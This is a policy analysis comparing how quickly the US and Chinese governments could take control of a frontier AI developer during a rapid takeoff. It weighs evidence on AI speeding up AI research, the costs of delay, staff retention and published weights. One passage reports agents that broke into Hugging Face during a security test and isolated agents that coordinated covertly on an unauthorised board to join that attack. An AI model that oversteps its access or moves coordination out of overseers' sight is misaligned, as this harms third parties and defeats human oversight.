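If Liang refused, officials would have a harder choice. Detaining him would be quick, but it would leave DeepSeek's managers running the company without the person who holds most of its votes. Cutting off computing power or demanding the weights would leave those managers in place. A mobilisation order or a new law could give officials clear authority over the company, but would also alert foreign governments and the company's staff that something important was happening there.

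## In a rapid takeoff, which government would be faster, and what would it control?

Washington would probably notice a rapid takeoff sooner than Beijing, and it has already got a developer to switch off two models within hours. Beijing could probably put its own people in charge of a developer sooner. Neither could recall models that are already public, or direct foreign developers that are only a few months behind.

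### How far AI is speeding up AI research

In a rapid takeoff, AI systems would write code, run experiments and suggest improvements, leading to better systems that do the same work faster. If this feedback loop is strong enough, a government that takes months to decide will face a very different technology by the time it acts.

The best public evidence on the loop's strength is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI's help. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of computing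 power or data, holding progress back. But METR understood that AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

The doubling is a rough estimate. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how analysts treat the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if they include other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check what persuaded METR.

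METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half, because a company has good reason to buy more computing power for experiments when its researchers become more productive. If that is right, the acceleration depends heavily on chips, which officials can find and switch off more easily than they can suppress ideas.

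Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks the doubling matters more than it sounds, because researchers' work is only one of several inputs to progress. AI must therefore be speeding up that work by much more than a factor of two, perhaps ten. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Some new algorithms help only in very large training runs, which makes a takeoff driven by software alone less likely. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, expects this effect to be small.

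There are signs of acceleration at OpenAI too. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain 2026), the error its models make in predicting text after pretraining, the first stage of training, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, points out that this measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

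Google reached a different conclusion about its own work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on a new model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, although AI was automating parts of it. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International. The companies may really differ, but Google was assessing itself, and both have commercial reasons to care how fast they appear to be moving.

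### What a delay costs

One way to measure the effect of delay is through algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the computing power needed falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, efficiency grows by a factor of 6^(*d*/365) over a delay of *d* days, or about 2.4 over 182 days. The developer can then get as much from its chips as it would have got from about 2.4 times as many at the start.

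If progress runs twice as fast, two years of gains fit into one and the annual factor becomes 6 × 6, or 36:

| Delay | Where that delay occurred | Growth at the estimated rate | Growth at twice that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | Taking control of AIG | 1.02 | 1.05 |
| 27 days | From Hegseth's announcement against Anthropic to the first court order blocking it | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 119 days | From Meta's purchase of Manus to Beijing's order | 1.8 | 3.2 |
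| 161 days | Taking control of Northern Rock | 2.2 | 4.9 |
| 182 days | One full term of a German trusteeship order | 2.4 | 6.0 |

This is an illustration, because nobody knows the rate of efficiency gains well. Ho and colleagues based their estimate on three families of Meta's Llama models and give a range from no improvement to fiftyfold a year. Over a six-month delay, efficiency could therefore stay the same or rise sevenfold. METR's doubling is also in what models can do, not in their efficiency. Cotra estimates that if better software caused the doubling, efficiency would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. That would raise the last figure in the table from 6 to between 9 and 15.

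The formula also assumes that research continues during the delay, so the kind of intervention matters as much as its date. Because the June order against Anthropic left most of the company's research running, it would have done little to slow a takeoff.

### Washington and Beijing, task by task

Taking charge of a developer involves several tasks, and neither government would be faster at all of them:

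| Task | Probably faster | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the danger | Washington | Moderate |
| Deciding to act | Too close to call | Weak |
| Halting a release | About equal | Good |
| Securing weights and computing power | Beijing, inside China | Weak |
| Replacing managers | Beijing | Moderate |
| Keeping the research going | Beijing at first, perhaps | Very weak |

Washington is better placed to notice a takeoff because it already has people looking at models. An executive order of June 2026 lets developers voluntarily give officials access to a model 30 days before release, according to The Cairo Review. Cloud companies can also warn officials, as Amazon's cloud business reportedly did about the problem with Fable 5. No outside evaluator appears to have published work on a Chinese developer comparable to METR's work at Anthropic. Chinese developers also don't have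 to register their internal models, and a takeoff could begin with one of these.

American officials could still miss the start of a rapid takeoff. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also said that the public version of the report understated the acceleration, so an official who relied on it would have underestimated the pace. Public benchmarks also lag. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, a doubling of the pace took two to three months to show up in the scores, and on average 38% of the simulations without any acceleration produced a false alarm. At the doubled rate in the worked example, efficiency would grow by a factor of 1.8 to 2.4 before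 the change was visible.

Deciding is the hardest task to compare, because neither government has ever decided to take over an AI developer. Both can forbid something within days. Washington went from an ultimatum to a ban on Anthropic in three days, and Beijing stopped Nexperia's exports four days after the Dutch order. In the earlier cases, the governments that took control fastest faced a deadline, such as the day AIG would run out of money. A takeoff may have no such deadline. Progress might be only slightly faster each week, which would make it easy to wait for better evidence.

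Beijing has fewer people to persuade once its top leaders agree, but its agencies took years to reach that agreement on Baoshang. Washington had no settled procedure in June, and according to The Cairo Review, cloud companies, developers, intelligence agencies and the White House seem to have improvised one. They acted quickly, but an improvised decision about one product may not show how quickly Washington could decide about a whole company.

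Both governments can halt a release quickly, as Anthropic and Didi found. Beijing often doesn't need to, because a general chatbot can't launch in China without official permission.

Beijing could probably secure computing power faster than Washington, at least where a developer rents its machines from a state-owned company. Most large data centres in the United States belong to private firms, which would probably cooperate in an emergency but could challenge the government's demands in court. To secure a model's weights, officials must get a copy and also stop anyone else from copying the files, so they need to control passwords, backups and the staff who have access. Neither government is known to have done this.

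Beijing is also more likely to replace managers quickly. It can threaten a founder with detention or an exit ban, and a founder who gives in can appoint officials the same day. A quick replacement would be less certain if the founder refused. Washington replaced AIG's chief executive just as fast when it rescued the company, but a solvent developer could refuse such terms and keep its managers unless officials had clear legal power to remove them.

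Continuing the research depends on keeping the staff. American researchers can leave for a competitor at once, because California doesn't enforce noncompete agreements. Chinese engineers could also resign, but officials could stop them from going abroad and would have more influence over the domestic companies that might hire them. Beijing would probably keep more of the staff during the first few weeks. But Washington's existing tools mostly leave managers in place, which gives staff less reason to leave.

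### Would the company still work?

The usual argument against seizing a developer is that its value lies in people and habits that the state can't take. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard draws on a few years of technical work at a frontier developer to make this argument through a fictional story about Anthropic. The government first forces the company to hand over an existing model, which competitors soon overtake. It then demands a version that refuses fewer requests. Staff comply, but they stop working late and start writing memos to protect themselves, and the job takes twice as long as usual.

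Three or four key researchers leave within a month, and reorganising their teams slows everyone else. Investors worry about political risk, so the company struggles to pay for the computing power it has ordered. The government guarantees the company's debts in return for board seats, and secret work then divides the staff into those with security clearance and those without. Customers gradually leave, and the government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

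Each step is believable, but the events of 2026 are evidence against the early steps. Washington punished Anthropic in February and restricted its best models in June. METR's period of doubled progress, October 2025 to October 2026, includes both disputes. Investors had not fled either, since in early November the company was preparing what the Associated Press called possibly the biggest share offering ever. But Anthropic was resisting the government, which may have encouraged its staff to stay. A company that had lost and had government officials on site would be a harder test.

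Tadepalli uses a simple model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If a takeover halved a developer's effective research labour, progress would fall to 0.5^0.55, or about 68%, of its former pace. If officials also took half of the research computers for their own projects, it would fall to 50%. The model treats all researchers alike, so it would understate the damage if jhallard is right that a handful of them matter most.

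A slowdown would achieve the government's goal if it wanted to stop a takeoff, but not if it wanted the best AI model in the world. In the same quantitative model, officials who left the staff alone would have to switch off nearly four-fifths of the research computers to halve the pace.

jhallard also gives the best reply to the argument about staff. A developer that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers breaks under pressure, but one in which 15 executives oversee automated research looks much more like a defence contractor. Governments know how to deal with executives. They can replace them, sue them or bargain with them. A government that waited for AI to take over more of the research could therefore find the company easier to control.

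As of late 2026 this had happened only in part. Anthropic's staff told METR's researchers that AI might soon do important research by itself, not that it already did. Until then, automation may make departures more damaging. If AI lets each researcher do ten times as much, the company loses ten times as much work when one leaves, unless somebody else can direct the same systems equally well. A takeover may therefore do the most damage shortly before AI can do the research by itself, and the least once it can.

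### What would remain out of reach

A government that took over a developer in a day would still not control any weights the company had already published, because nobody can recall them. Many leading Chinese developers publish their weights. If Beijing took over DeepSeek or Moonshot tomorrow, it would have no more power over their published models than anyone else with enough chips to run them. In cybersecurity, the best published model in October 2026 scored about the same as the best unpublished ones had six or seven months earlier, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If that gap held, seizing a leading American model would keep its hacking abilities out of public hands for about half a year.

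Weights in an overseas data centre are easier to retrieve, but only with the help of the centre's operator or the local government. The Dutch government had this problem at Nexperia, whose lawful directors couldn't get into its factory in China. Beijing could press a developer's founders in China to shut down a foreign cluster. Washington could ask an ally for help, which might be quick but would depend on the ally's courts as well as American ones.

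Competition reduces the value of controlling any single company. In October Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and Google's latest model was close behind. In late 2025 Ho and colleagues found the ten best models within about 0.2 units of each other. The frontier rose 0.55 units a year, so the gap was roughly four months. If Washington halted one company for 161 days, a competitor at that distance could overtake it. To prevent this, Washington would have to act against at least three companies at once, and even then Chinese developers could continue. Chinese regulators have seized nine related companies in one day, but only after dealing with the group for 42 months.

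Agents already running would also be hard to control. A new chief executive can order staff to stop them, but the staff may not know where every agent is running or what access it has. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a security test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Officials who had just arrived at a developer would depend on its engineers to understand and resolve an incident like this. Cutting the power to a data centre would stop the agents inside it, along with everything else running there, but not any copies elsewhere.

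### Two scenarios and what has happened since

Two widely read scenarios of a takeoff give governments a large role. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner imagines an American project that is looser than a formal seizure. The leading developers might work for the government much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or form a joint venture with it, while a few hundred of their researchers move to a secure site. He expects China to mount an all-out national effort that relies partly on stolen American secrets, but he says much less about how the state would take control of Chinese companies.

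*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a scenario in which the Chinese leadership nationalises AI research in mid-2026, merges the work of the country's developers under one company and sends most new chips to a guarded site beside a nuclear power station. The American government considers nationalisation in early 2027 but settles for placing security staff inside the leading developer. After a leak that autumn, officials join the company's leaders on an oversight committee. The officials consider replacing the chief executive but back down when employees protest. In one of the two endings, the president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down competitors' projects and give most of their computing power to the leading developer.

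These scenarios are meant to work through possibilities in detail, so a missed date doesn't refute them. But on China, they differ greatly from what happened. By December 2026 there was no sign of a merged national developer. DeepSeek and Moonshot were separate companies raising money from investors, and the state had taken a tiny direct stake in one of them.

The scenario's account of the United States looks somewhat closer to events. The US government had threatened a developer with the Defense Production Act a year before officials in the scenario start discussing nationalisation, and Congress was considering a draft bill to put government evaluators inside AI companies. A draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with superintelligence, according to The Cairo Review, which interprets this as contingency planning. But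 there was still no government project, and companies gave officials early access voluntarily.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judges that METR's doubling puts Anthropic several months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*. At the doubled rate in the worked example, three months would multiply algorithmic efficiency by about 2.4. If Mowshowitz is right, officials have less time to prepare than they do in the scenario. Officials in Beijing have not taken the first step that they take in the scenario.
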